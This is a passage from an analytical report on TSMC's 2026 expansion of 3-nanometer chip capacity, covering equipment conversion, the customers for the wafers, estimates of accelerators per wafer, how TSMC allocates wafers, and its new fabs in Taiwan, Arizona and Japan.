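With the simpler process and faster machines, the same increase takes about half as many scanners as the 2021 estimate suggests. TSMC could buy them, move them from 5-nanometer lines, or do both. It would also need enough etching, deposition and measuring machines, because a shortage of any one type would limit the whole line's output.

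### What TSMC gives up at 5 nanometers

A scanner processes fewer wafers after it moves to 3-nanometer work, because each wafer needs more exposures. If a 5-nanometer wafer needs 14 exposures and a 3-nanometer wafer needs 19, then 30,000 wafers at 3 nanometers take as much scanner time as about 41,000 at 5 nanometers. If TSMC took all of that time from busy 5-nanometer lines, it would lose about 41,000 wafers a month to gain 30,000.

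This exchange roughly breaks even in revenue. TSMC would lose about $2.0 billion a quarter from 5-nanometer wafers, at the 2021 price of about $16,500 each given by SemiAnalysis. It would gain about $2.3 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, at the $25,000 each assumed earlier. If the 5-nanometer price is higher today, the small net gain could become a loss. Conversion pays off much better when 5-nanometer machines have spare capacity, or when a customer is moving its own orders from one node to the other. This may be why Wei said in January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that the company converts capacity only "wherever necessary".

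TSMC's accounts do not yet show much of a loss. The next table estimates revenue from the two older nodes using the same method as for 3-nanometer revenue earlier, so the amounts are again upper limits.

| Quarter | 5-nanometer share of wafer revenue | 5-nanometer revenue, at most | 7-nanometer share | 7-nanometer revenue, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 37% | $7.0 billion | 19% | $3.6 billion |
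| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 35% | $11.8 billion | 14% | $4.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 36% | $12.9 billion | 13% | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $13.3 billion | 11% | $4.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 28% | $13.1 billion | 10% | $4.7 billion |

The 5-nanometer share of revenue fell from 36 to 28 percent within two quarters, mainly because total revenue grew. In dollars, 5-nanometer revenue was roughly flat from the second quarter to the third, with a decline small enough to come from rounding in the published shares. Up to the third quarter, TSMC seems to have given up growth at 5 nanometers rather than existing sales, although higher prices could hide a modest fall in the number of wafers.

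Over a longer period, 5-nanometer revenue nearly doubled even though TSMC was converting equipment throughout. TSMC's first Arizona fab, which began high-volume production in late 2024, is probably part of the reason. It uses N4, a variant of the 5-nanometer node, so it can take over some work from Taiwan.

Because of the cycle time, any conversions that TSMC made in the summer of 2026 would begin to reduce shipments only toward the end of the year. The third-quarter figures therefore provide little information about them.

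### More wafers from the same machines

On every earnings call in 2026, TSMC said it was increasing productivity to get more wafers out of its fabs. It has not explained how or given a percentage. Manufacturers usually do this by shortening maintenance, speeding up recipes, running fewer test wafers and scheduling work so that the scarcest machines never sit idle. Only improvements at the slowest group of machines raise the whole line's output. If the scanners limit production, faster etching only lengthens the queue of wafers waiting for them.

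In a large fab, a small improvement in machine availability can add thousands of wafers a month. Suppose a fab starts 150,000 wafers a month, and the machines that limit its output are available 85 percent of the time. If engineers raised that to 90 percent, the fab could start almost 9,000 more wafers a month without new machines. Using all its idle capacity would add only about 5,000, assuming the fab runs at the company-wide utilization of 96.6 percent that S&P Global reported for the second quarter.

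TSMC also shares work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, which it calls cross-node capacity optimization. A line with free time takes on individual steps or orders from a busier one, without the long-term change in a machine's use that conversion involves. Older machines can often make the coarse wiring layers that sit above an advanced chip's finest layers. Global Semi Research reports that 5- and 3-nanometer wafers use some of the same equipment for their wiring layers, and that TSMC has moved some orders from other fabs to Fab 15 as a result.

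The opportunity was greater when the older lines were less busy. In April 2024, Wei ruled out converting 7-nanometer equipment to 5 nanometers because he expected demand for 7-nanometer chips to recover. Revenue from those chips did recover, from at most $3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to about $4.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The newsletter Global Semi Research reports that Fab 15 had long run at about 70 percent of capacity but was full by early 2026, with an output of 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day. A full fab seems likely to have less space to clear for 3-nanometer equipment and less machine time to lend, although the newsletter argues that the fuller fab frees up space.

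TSMC sometimes treats its 3- and 5-nanometer nodes as one pool. On the July call, an analyst recalled a TSMC chart that showed their combined capacity growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it in five years. Wei replied that the number was now bigger. Conversion between the two nodes cannot produce that growth, because it only moves capacity from one to the other and may even reduce the combined number of wafers. The growth has to come from new machines, higher productivity or help from the 7-nanometer lines.

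### Getting equipment sooner

In January, Wei said that TSMC was pulling forward the schedules of its existing fabs in Taiwan and Arizona as far as possible. On a call in April, an analyst suggested that cleanroom space was limiting how fast the company could expand. Wei answered that TSMC had to build cleanrooms and buy tools faster, and that it was working with builders and equipment suppliers to pull its schedule forward. Asked about capital spending on the same call, he said the company was trying to "pull in all the equipment as we can".

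Early delivery of equipment helps only where the cleanroom is already finished. It brings capacity forward without changing the final amount. If equipment for 10,000 wafers a month arrives three months early, TSMC can start 30,000 more wafers in total. Of all the methods, early delivery best fits the August report, in which the date changed but the figure of 180,000 did not. TSMC has not made that connection, and Wei's answers in April were about the company's expansion as a whole.

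Equipment became harder to get, or at least more expensive, as the year went on. In July, Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks because it plans with its suppliers well in advance, while Wei said it was now paying inflated prices for tools. By October, Huang described equipment supply as tight, according to the transcript Zhang published. TSMC was also equipping its 2-nanometer fabs and its second fab in Arizona, so a machine that arrived early did not necessarily go to a 3-nanometer line in Taiwan.

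### Why TSMC changed its policy

On the April call, Wei said TSMC historically did not add capacity to a node once it had reached its target. He said the company was making an exception at 3 nanometers because of strong demand for AI applications. When an analyst asked which applications justified expanding so long after the node's launch, he cited AI and high-performance computing.

Wei did not explain the old policy, but the reason was probably that a machine bought late in a node's life might not get enough work to pay for itself. Makers of high-end phones usually move to the next node after a few years, which frees capacity for other customers. AI chips changed this pattern because they moved to the node later. In April 2024, most AI accelerators still used the 5-nanometer generation, and Wei said that customers were working on the move to 3 and then 2 nanometers to save power. AI companies'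 demand for 3-nanometer wafers was therefore still growing at the stage when TSMC would have expected phone makers to start leaving an earlier node.

The exception applies most clearly to the new fabs. Converting equipment in 2024 probably did not break the policy, since 3-nanometer wafers then brought in only 9 percent of wafer revenue and the node was almost certainly still below its target. TSMC has not published that target, but Global Semi Research put it at 150,000 wafers a month and wrote that the company had reached it by the end of 2025. Economic Daily News reported 150,000 as the original expectation for the end of 2026. If the target was about 150,000, the additional 30,000 wafers a month would be the first increase ruled out by the old policy.

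Adding them to existing buildings also left more land for newer technology. Wei said that TSMC gives its newest node, currently 2 nanometers, priority for land in Taiwan because production in the early years has to stay close to research and development. The company also plans to wind down Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old fabs that process smaller wafers, and use the space to support its leading-edge business.

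## Who wants the wafers, and what are they used for?

Most of the 3-nanometer wafers that TSMC makes in 2026 become chips for AI data centers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of the year's output and expected phones and PCs to take most of the rest. Nvidia accounts for more of the growth than any other customer, but Google, Amazon and AMD have also moved accelerators to the node. The early ramp adds little supply for these customers, at most 60,000 to 90,000 wafers in total, or about 3 to 5 percent of a year's output.

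Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also describe which chips use the node. The table combines their account with the memory parts TSMC mentioned in April.

| Buyer | Chips on 3-nanometer wafers | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU, Vera CPU, network switches | Rubin succeeds Blackwell, a 5-nanometer-class chip |
| Google, through Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 | v7 was already in production in 2025 |
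| Broadcom | Tomahawk 6 network switch | Sold to data center operators |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Wafer starts from early 2026 |
| AMD | MI350X; supporting dies of the MI400 | The MI400's compute dies use 2 nanometers |
| Meta | MTIA | Much lower volumes |
| Apple | A17 to A19 for phones, M3 to M5 for Macs | Next generation moves to 2 nanometers |
| Qualcomm and MediaTek | Snapdragon 8 Elite, Dimensity | Mostly phones |
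| Intel | Lunar Lake, Arrow Lake | PC processors |
| Memory makers | Base dies for high-bandwidth memory | No quantities published |

### Nvidia

TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on 4NP, a version of its 5-nanometer node. Their successor, Rubin, uses N3P. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, Nvidia's orders move from TSMC's 5-nanometer lines to its 3-nanometer lines. Converting equipment costs TSMC the least during this shift. The shift will continue beyond 2026, since Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to ship in higher volumes than Rubin for the full year.

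A Rubin GPU is a package with two compute dies. SemiAnalysis describes each as reticle-sized, meaning as large as a scanner can print in one exposure, or about 860 square millimeters. Blackwell has the same two-die layout, but Rubin puts the input and output circuits on separate small dies. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 336 billion transistors and 288 gigabytes of memory for the whole GPU.

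Nvidia needs 3-nanometer wafers for other parts of the system too. All the silicon in Vera, the general-purpose processor (CPU) that works alongside Rubin, uses N3P. Chiam and colleagues also list as 3-nanometer parts the NVLink 6 switch, which connects the GPUs, the Spectrum 6 switch for the wider network, and the signal processors in the optical links. Counting only GPUs therefore understates how many 3-nanometer wafers Nvidia uses.

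Jensen Huang asked TSMC for more wafers when he visited Taiwan in November 2025. Wei confirmed the request but said the number was confidential, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Nvidia CEO Huang sees strong demand for Blackwell chips* (2025), so the figure that circulated afterwards comes from the press. TechNode, relaying Icsmart, reported that more than 35,000 of the 60,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned to add would go exclusively to Nvidia. *TSMC's 3nm Process Has Entered 'Golden Period Of Mass Production'* (Sohail, 2025), citing Commercial Times, also put Nvidia's increase at 35,000 a month. The two accounts may well share a source, since both also give a planned total of 160,000.

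TechNode wrongly linked the wafers to Blackwell Ultra as well as Rubin. Blackwell Ultra belongs to the 5-nanometer generation and gains nothing from 3-nanometer capacity. The article also linked the wafers to Nvidia's goal of shipping 20 million AI chips within five quarters. That is misleading if Blackwell outsells Rubin through 2026, because most of those chips would then come from 5-nanometer-class wafers.

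Sohail's date doesn't fit later reports either. According to the article, TSMC would go from 100,000–110,000 wafers a month to 160,000 by the end of 2025. Economic Daily News later put the year-end level at 120,000 to 130,000, an increase of at most 30,000, which is less than the 35,000 a month reported for Nvidia alone. If Nvidia got that many, at least some must have come in 2026, which would also fit Rubin's timing.

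### Google and Broadcom

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from Broadcom, an American chip company. Broadcom also places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, as Liu explains in *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough*. News reports about 3-nanometer demand therefore name Broadcom and leave out Google. Liu counts Broadcom among the companies that repeatedly made requests like Nvidia's to TSMC.

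Google adopted TSMC's 3-nanometer technology before Nvidia. Its seventh-generation TPU uses the N3E process, and the eighth generation also uses a process in the 3-nanometer family. Chiam and colleagues expected a large increase in TPU shipments in 2026, partly because Google now supplies outside customers, such as the AI company Anthropic, as well as its own data centers.

Broadcom also needs 3-nanometer wafers for its own Tomahawk 6 switch. The August reports listed the customers but not which of their chips had driven the increase, so they do not show how much of Broadcom's demand came from Google.

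### AMD and Amazon

AMD's previous-generation accelerator, the MI350X, uses 3 nanometers. Its newest, the MI400, uses two nodes. The compute dies, which AMD calls XCDs, move to 2 nanometers. The AID and MID dies, which connect the compute dies with one another and with the rest of the system, stay at 3 nanometers.

A larger order for AMD's MI400 raises demand at both nodes, and a shortage at either one can hold up the finished product. Because the MI400 uses both nodes, AMD's growth translates into 3-nanometer wafers less directly than Nvidia's does. AMD also sells CPUs, which Morgan Stanley's analysts expect to matter more in 2027. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports their prediction that demand for processors for AI agents will raise AMD's share of TSMC's advanced packaging and lower Nvidia's. Nvidia could still receive more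 packaging than before, because the total is growing.

Amazon may be one of the fastest-growing buyers, though the August reports did not name it. Its Trainium3 accelerator uses N3P, and Chiam and colleagues reported that wafers for the chip would enter production starting in early 2026, with a large rise in output in the second half. By September, supply chain sources had told Chen that Amazon had sent TSMC more AI chip designs and that its chip design unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometer capacity as a result. Chen's sources still described Nvidia and Apple as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced production and packaging.

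### CPUs for AI agents, and memory

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps. Between calls to the AI model, it may run a program, search a database or open a web page, and much of that work runs on ordinary CPUs. Data centers that run agents therefore need more CPUs for each accelerator. On TSMC's July call, Wei described a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centers and said that nearly all the companies that design them are TSMC customers, whether they use the x86, Arm or RISC-V instruction set. In October, according to the transcript Zhang published, Wei again named CPUs for agents, along with networking chips, as sources of demand in addition to accelerators.

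Neither statement includes a number or specifies which node the CPUs use. Nvidia's Vera is a 3-nanometer server CPU. TrendForce's April summary, which relied on the technology site TweakTown for this point, named CPUs, along with GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, as the main source of demand at the node. It also listed Intel and carmakers among the customers using up capacity.

Memory makers are less obvious buyers. In high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies sits on a base die that passes data between the stack and the processor. On TSMC's April call, Wei listed these base dies among the AI and high-performance computing uses of 3-nanometer technology. A Rubin GPU has eight memory stacks. If each had a 3-nanometer base die of 100 square millimeters, a size chosen only for illustration, the eight base dies would cover as much area as one 800-square-millimeter compute die. TSMC has not said how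 many of its wafers memory makers buy, and base dies made on older nodes don't use 3-nanometer capacity.

### Phones and PCs

Until 2026, most demand for 3-nanometer wafers came from phones and PCs. Apple has used the node for three generations each of iPhone and Mac chips. Qualcomm and MediaTek use it for high-end Android phone chips, and Intel uses it for PC processors.

Apple is now moving from 3-nanometer to 2-nanometer chips. Sohail reported that the company had four 2-nanometer chips in development for 2026 and had allegedly secured more than half of TSMC's initial 2-nanometer capacity. Apple can therefore order fewer 3-nanometer wafers and still be what Chen's sources called one of TSMC's two dominant customers.

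Rising memory prices are reducing demand from the rest of the phone market. AI data centers use so much memory that phone makers have to pay more for it, which raises phone prices. Phone companies had placed orders expecting unit sales to grow by a few percent in 2026, but by March Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a decline of more than 10 percent. Wei was less worried in April, saying that the market for phones and PCs was somewhat softer but that high-end phones, the ones that use 3-nanometer chips, were doing better.

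### How the demand divides

SemiAnalysis based its 60 percent estimate on its own models of foundry capacity and accelerator shipments. Such models usually start with a forecast of how many of each chip will ship, then use die size and yield to calculate the number of wafers needed. An error in the assumed yield of one large chip can shift all the shares. "AI" in this estimate covers accelerators, the CPUs that work with them and networking chips, so it is broader than a count of GPUs and TPUs.

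The forecast is from March 12, about six weeks before Economic Daily News reported that year-end capacity would be 30,000 wafers a month higher than first expected. If most of those additional wafers went to AI customers, the AI share for 2026 would be somewhat higher than forecast.

Chiam and colleagues expected the AI share to rise to 86 percent in 2027. The next table converts both shares into wafers, assuming an average output of 150,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 180,000 in 2027. These output figures come from press reports, not from the totals in SemiAnalysis's models.

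| Wafers per year | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.08 million | 1.86 million | +0.78 million |
| Phones, PCs and other uses | 0.72 million | 0.30 million | −0.42 million |
| Total | 1.80 million | 2.16 million | +0.36 million |

On these assumptions, AI customers would get more of their additional wafers from the decline in other uses than from TSMC's higher output. New fabs would raise the 2027 total and reduce the effect, but probably not by much in their first year. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of the shift to phone makers' existing plans to move to 2 nanometers, and part to the shortage, which gives them a reason to move sooner.

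TSMC's accounts, which cover all nodes, show the same trend. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 66 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 68 percent in the third. Phones' share fell from 22 to 21 percent, but phone revenue still grew by 10 percent, to about $9.8 billion.

Phone revenue may have fallen at 3 nanometers. Revenue from 2-nanometer wafers rose by up to $2.5 billion in the same quarter that total phone revenue rose by about $1 billion. If phone chips accounted for more than half of the growth at 2 nanometers, phone revenue from all other nodes combined must have fallen.

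### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that TSMC's customers can get from 30,000 more wafers a month depends on the size of the dies, the yield and the number of dies in each package. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

n = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die, and the second removes the incomplete dies along the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, the result is about 64, which the earlier yield example rounded down to 60.

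If 60 percent of the dies are usable, each wafer yields about 38 usable dies, enough for about 19 accelerators with two compute dies each. At that rate, 30,000 wafers a month would supply roughly 576,000 accelerators a month, or 6.9 million a year. The 60 percent assumption is higher than the 45 percent from the simple defect formula because some faulty dies can still be sold.

| Assumption | Accelerators per wafer | From 30,000 wafers a month |
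|---|---|---|
| Yield of 45% | 14.4 | 432,000 |
| Yield of 60% | 19.2 | 576,000 |
| Yield of 75% | 24.0 | 720,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's ratio for Rubin | 6.4 | 192,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's ratio for TPU v7 | 13.7 | 412,000 |

The last two rows come from a different calculation. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of those wafers, about 109,000, could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs. At that rate, each wafer would supply about 6.4 Rubin GPUs, a third of the number in the worked example.

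Yield alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. To get only 6.4 GPUs from a wafer of 64 dies, with two dies in each GPU, the yield would have to be 20 percent, which is very low for a node in its fourth year. SemiAnalysis may have included the other 3-nanometer chips that a Rubin system needs, such as the input and output dies, the Vera CPUs and the switches. At a yield of 45 percent, 6.4 GPUs per wafer would leave room for about two and a half more large dies per GPU. That seems like a lot, but lower yields and additional chips together could plausibly explain the gap.

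The lower ratio is probably the better guide for Nvidia's systems, because customers can't use the GPUs without the chips around them. The worked example is closer to an upper limit, since it assumes every wafer carries only compute dies. Both calculations also assume enough packaging and memory are available.

### How much the acceleration adds

Producing 30,000 more wafers a month adds 360,000 every year. Reaching that level two to three months early adds far fewer, and only once. If monthly starts jumped from 150,000 to 180,000 in a single step, a two-month lead would add 60,000 wafers and a three-month lead 90,000. That is 3 to 5 percent of a year's output, which is 1.8 to 2.2 million wafers at those rates.

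With the steady rise assumed earlier, the gain is half as large.

| | Lead of two months | Lead of three months |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wafers, single step | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Additional wafers, steady rise | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Accelerators from the steady rise, yield of 60% | 576,000 | 864,000 |
| Rubin GPUs from the steady rise, SemiAnalysis's ratio | 192,000 | 288,000 |

Even these amounts could be too high. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives a range of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. If that was the starting point, TSMC had only 5,000 to 20,000 wafers a month left to add, and adding them two to three months early would yield at most 10,000 to 60,000 extra wafers.

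A fall in phone sales could free as many wafers as the faster ramp adds. By SemiAnalysis's count, a 10 percent cut in phone makers' 3-nanometer orders would release about 44,000 wafers in a year, nearly as many as a steady ramp would add by finishing three months early. A 25 percent cut would release more than the largest estimate in the table. For an AI company that wants more chips in the next year, phone orders may matter at least as much as whether TSMC reaches 180,000 wafers in October or December.

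### How TSMC divides the wafers

On TSMC's July call, Wei rejected the idea of raising prices until demand fell to match supply. He said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase and that he did not want to squeeze them out of their markets. The smaller increase reported for 3-nanometer wafers has left demand above supply, so TSMC has to decide how many wafers each customer gets.

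In April, Wei told analysts that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." He said TSMC aims to support all customers on all platforms, its term for markets such as phones, cars and high-performance computing. TSMC has not published a rule for dividing the wafers, such as giving each customer the same fraction of its order.

In July, when an analyst asked about the outlook for different kinds of AI chips, Wei said TSMC works with its customers to allocate wafers so that the supply of CPUs, GPUs and XPUs (custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs) stays in balance. Balance matters because a data center operator with too few CPUs cannot use all its GPUs, so the wafers used for the surplus GPUs bring no benefit until the CPUs arrive. TSMC also judges demand itself instead of simply accepting customers' forecasts.

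Writing for SemiAnalysis, Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. They say TSMC favors AI customers because AI chips, with their larger dies and more complex packaging, sell for more, and because AI has produced most of TSMC's growth. AI companies also commit to purchases years ahead, while the phone and PC markets are saturated.

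Both accounts could be accurate. TSMC may treat Nvidia and AMD alike and still favor AI over phones, because rewarding early and long commitments has that effect without singling out any company. But a clear priority for AI would be hard to reconcile with Wei's promise to support all platforms. The shift in TSMC's revenue does not show whether TSMC favors AI, since phone makers were moving to 2 nanometers anyway and expected weaker sales.

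Allocations also change during the year. In September, Chen reported that TSMC had adjusted them after major customers changed their orders and their production and packaging arrangements. A month later, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly in its October earnings call.

Customers that get too few wafers can keep an old product on sale for longer, move straight to 2 nanometers or go to another foundry. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla has placed two generations of its AI chips with both Samsung and TSMC, and that Samsung now makes some chips for Nvidia's data center business. Changing foundries is slow because a design for one company's process needs extensive changes to work on another's. In July, Wei said that it takes about five years.

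## Where are the new 3-nanometer fabs, and when will they produce?

TSMC is adding 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Wei presented three in April 2026, and TSMC reportedly added a fourth in October. The earliest should start volume production in the first half of 2027, too late to contribute to the 2026 ramp. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, but only one fab there is known to be for 3-nanometer chips. Most of the money is for later nodes and packaging.

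| Site | Status | First date for volume production | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | Announced in April 2026 | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Phoenix, Arizona | Building finished in 2025 | 2026 | Second half of 2027, reportedly the third quarter |
| Second fab in Kumamoto, Japan | Changed from older nodes to 3-nanometer | End of 2027 | 2028 |
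| Further fab in Tainan | Reportedly announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 | First half of 2028 |

A fab is still nearly empty when it starts volume production. If filling one takes one to two years, as Wei estimated, the first Tainan fab will reach full output between early 2028 and mid-2029, and Kumamoto will in 2029 or 2030.

TSMC has not said how many wafers each fab will make. Global Semi Research assumes 25,000 a month for one phase. If each of the three fabs announced in April made that many, they would raise the monthly total by 75,000, from 180,000 to 255,000. That is slightly above the range of 220,000 to 250,000 that China Times reported for when the new fabs are running.

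Very little of this will arrive in 2027. If the Tainan fab ramps up steadily to full capacity over one year and each wafer takes four months to finish, a January start would produce about 67,000 wafers by the end of the year, and a start at the end of June would produce about 4,000. The higher number is about 3 percent of a year's output at 180,000 wafers a month.

### Tainan, and the land for 2 nanometers

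Two of the three fabs announced in April are outside Taiwan, largely because TSMC reserves land at home for its newest node, which still needs frequent changes from the engineers who developed it. By 2026, the 3-nanometer process had been in production for more than three years and needed far fewer changes, so TSMC could more easily copy it to a distant site.

TSMC is now in the early stage of ramping 2-nanometer production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. The new 3-nanometer fab joins the existing cluster in Tainan, so it takes no space at either site and can share staff and suppliers with Fab 18.

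TSMC probably started the building well before it announced the fab. Production should start within 14 months of the April 2026 announcement, and a fab takes at least two years to build, so construction had to be under way by mid-2025. In April, TSMC may therefore have mostly been deciding which node to install in a building already under construction. The same reasoning applies to the further Tainan fab, since mid-2028 is only 20 months after October 2026.

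TSMC brings each node to Arizona years after Taiwan. Volume production at 3 nanometers should begin in Phoenix almost five years after it began in Tainan, and the gap for 2 nanometers will probably be four to five years. The next node, A14, should enter volume production in 2028, but TSMC has given no date for making it in Arizona.

### Why TSMC could move Arizona forward

TSMC has changed the production date for its second Arizona fab several times. In December 2022, it announced that it would start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, and in 2025 the trade publication Verdict described the fab as a 2-nanometer plant. In January 2026, Wei moved the start to the second half of 2027, which is earlier than the revised date but at least half a year later than first planned.

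Wei said American customers had urged TSMC to go faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC could agree because the building was already complete and mainly needed equipment. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cited a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC planned to bring in the first machines between July and September 2026. Qualifying the lines and ramping up production can then take up to a year after installation.

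A year from that quarter is the third quarter of 2027, the date given in EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). This may not be a further acceleration, because Wei had already announced the second half of 2027, which includes the third quarter. TSMC's status page for Arizona still listed the second half as of early December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

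Experience at the first Arizona fab should help. The City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects the fab to produce more than 100 million of its chips in 2026. If these chips averaged 100 square millimeters and 90 percent of them worked, Apple would need about 14,500 wafers a month. This is only an illustration, since watch chips are much smaller than phone chips, but it suggests that the site is already well past pilot production.

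Customers still have to qualify their designs on the new line, even if TSMC already makes the same chip in Tainan, and they need somewhere to package the dies. TSMC had started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant by April, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), and plans to offer packaging there before 2029. Until then, AI dies from the second fab will have to go to Taiwan or to another company's plant for packaging. Phone processors depend less on this step because they don't need CoWoS.

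### Why Kumamoto changed to 3 nanometers

TSMC runs its Japanese fabs through JASM, a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota. When the partners announced the second fab in February 2024, they planned to open it by the end of 2027 and make chips there with 6-nanometer or older technology. On the April 2026 call, Wei said TSMC now planned to use 3-nanometer technology at the fab, with volume production in 2028. The change therefore delayed the fab by up to a year.

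Wei presented the decision as part of the worldwide response to demand for AI chips and gave no reason specific to Japan. One likely reason is that TSMC had little need for another 7-nanometer-class fab. Fab 15 in Taiwan, which makes such wafers, had spare capacity for years. It was full by early 2026, though partly with work for newer nodes.

On the July call, TSMC said demand for still older technology was not that strong outside areas such as power-management chips and image sensors. The company is expanding image-sensor production at the first Kumamoto fab, so it can serve that market without the second one.

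The change was also easier because it came before the equipment arrived. A 3-nanometer line needs many more EUV scanners than a 6-nanometer line, along with the power supply to run them. Planning for these in advance is much cheaper than rebuilding a finished cleanroom.

The local market for 3-nanometer chips is less certain. Wei listed cars and connected devices among the node's uses, and these would suit JASM's Japanese shareholders, but AI and high-performance computing account for most of the growth. Much of Kumamoto's output may go to the same American companies that buy wafers from Tainan.

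### How the Arizona commitment reached $265 billion

TSMC's plan for Arizona has grown to 22 times its original size. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) describes most of the increases.

| Date | Total commitment | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Second fab, for 3 nanometers |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Third fab |
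| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | At least four more plants, for 2 nanometers and below and for packaging |
| December 4, 2026 | $265 billion | No new money |

The last step caused some confusion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion. President Trump, also there, said this brought the total to $365 billion. In *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, Deutscher (2026) reported the $100 billion as new money on top of the $265 billion.

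A TSMC spokesperson then corrected this, as Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports. The $100 billion was the amount Wei had announced in July, and the company's official investment in Arizona was still $265 billion. A White House official nevertheless repeated the $365 billion figure when Reuters asked about the difference. TSMC is the better authority on its own spending, and its statement matches the July transcript, in which an analyst gave the new total as $265 billion and Wei did not object.

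TSMC's announcement of the groundbreaking, as relayed in Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), lists 4-, 3- and 2-nanometer technology and A14 as the processes for the whole 2,000-acre site without assigning them to individual fabs. The company describes the project only as a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar initiative". Other statements provide some of the missing details.

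| Arizona plant | Technology | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Building complete; production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometer and A16, its successor | Production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Probably 2-nanometer or later | Early construction in 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Probably 2-nanometer or later | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no production date |
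| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction in 2026 |

The 3-nanometer fab accounts for a small part of the $265 billion total. Under the April 2024 plan, three fabs would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. At that price, the 3-nanometer fab, the second of the three, would be about 8 percent of the total. Costs have probably risen since, but even at twice the price it would be about a sixth.

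The number of plants is not entirely clear. TSMC's current plans list six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, not counting the July addition. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) adds four facilities to those eight plants, for a total of 12. The Arizona Commerce Authority also counts 12, but lists ten fabs and two packaging plants, apparently treating all four additions as logic fabs. But Wei agreed in July that his "four or more" fabs included packaging.

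TSMC and the US government also explain the July increase differently. Wei attributed it to demand from American customers, while the Department of Commerce called it a result of the trade and investment deal the US and Taiwan announced in January. Both probably played a part. Customers had been asking for more Arizona production before the deal, but demand alone does not determine where TSMC builds.

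TSMC has set no schedule for the additional $100 billion. When an analyst asked for one in July, Wei said it would depend on the market. The Phoenix Business Journal reported that the earlier $165 billion plan already extended beyond 2030. The second fab is the only part of the Arizona expansion that matters to a company that needs 3-nanometer wafers in 2027 or 2028.

### What slows the overseas fabs and makes them expensive

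A labor shortage delayed the first Arizona fab. In July 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could not find enough workers skilled enough to install equipment in a chip factory. TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025 and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. The fab entered volume production in late 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date.

TSMC expected its first three fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, but Evertiq reports that the completed site is now projected to employ more than 18,000 people. That is equivalent to about 13 percent of the Phoenix area's jobs in occupations relevant to semiconductors, which a local development agency puts at more than 140,000. TSMC offers free training and hires technicians without college degrees. Construction will take many years, so TSMC has time to train people, but it needs staff for the second fab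 by 2027.

TSMC expects new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points early in their ramp and by 3 to 4 points later. At its expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that would be $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year at first and $5.3 billion to $7.0 billion later. The estimate covers all overseas fabs, including those in Japan and Germany that make older chips, not just the 3-nanometer expansion.

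A simple formula connects this estimate to the cost of an overseas wafer:

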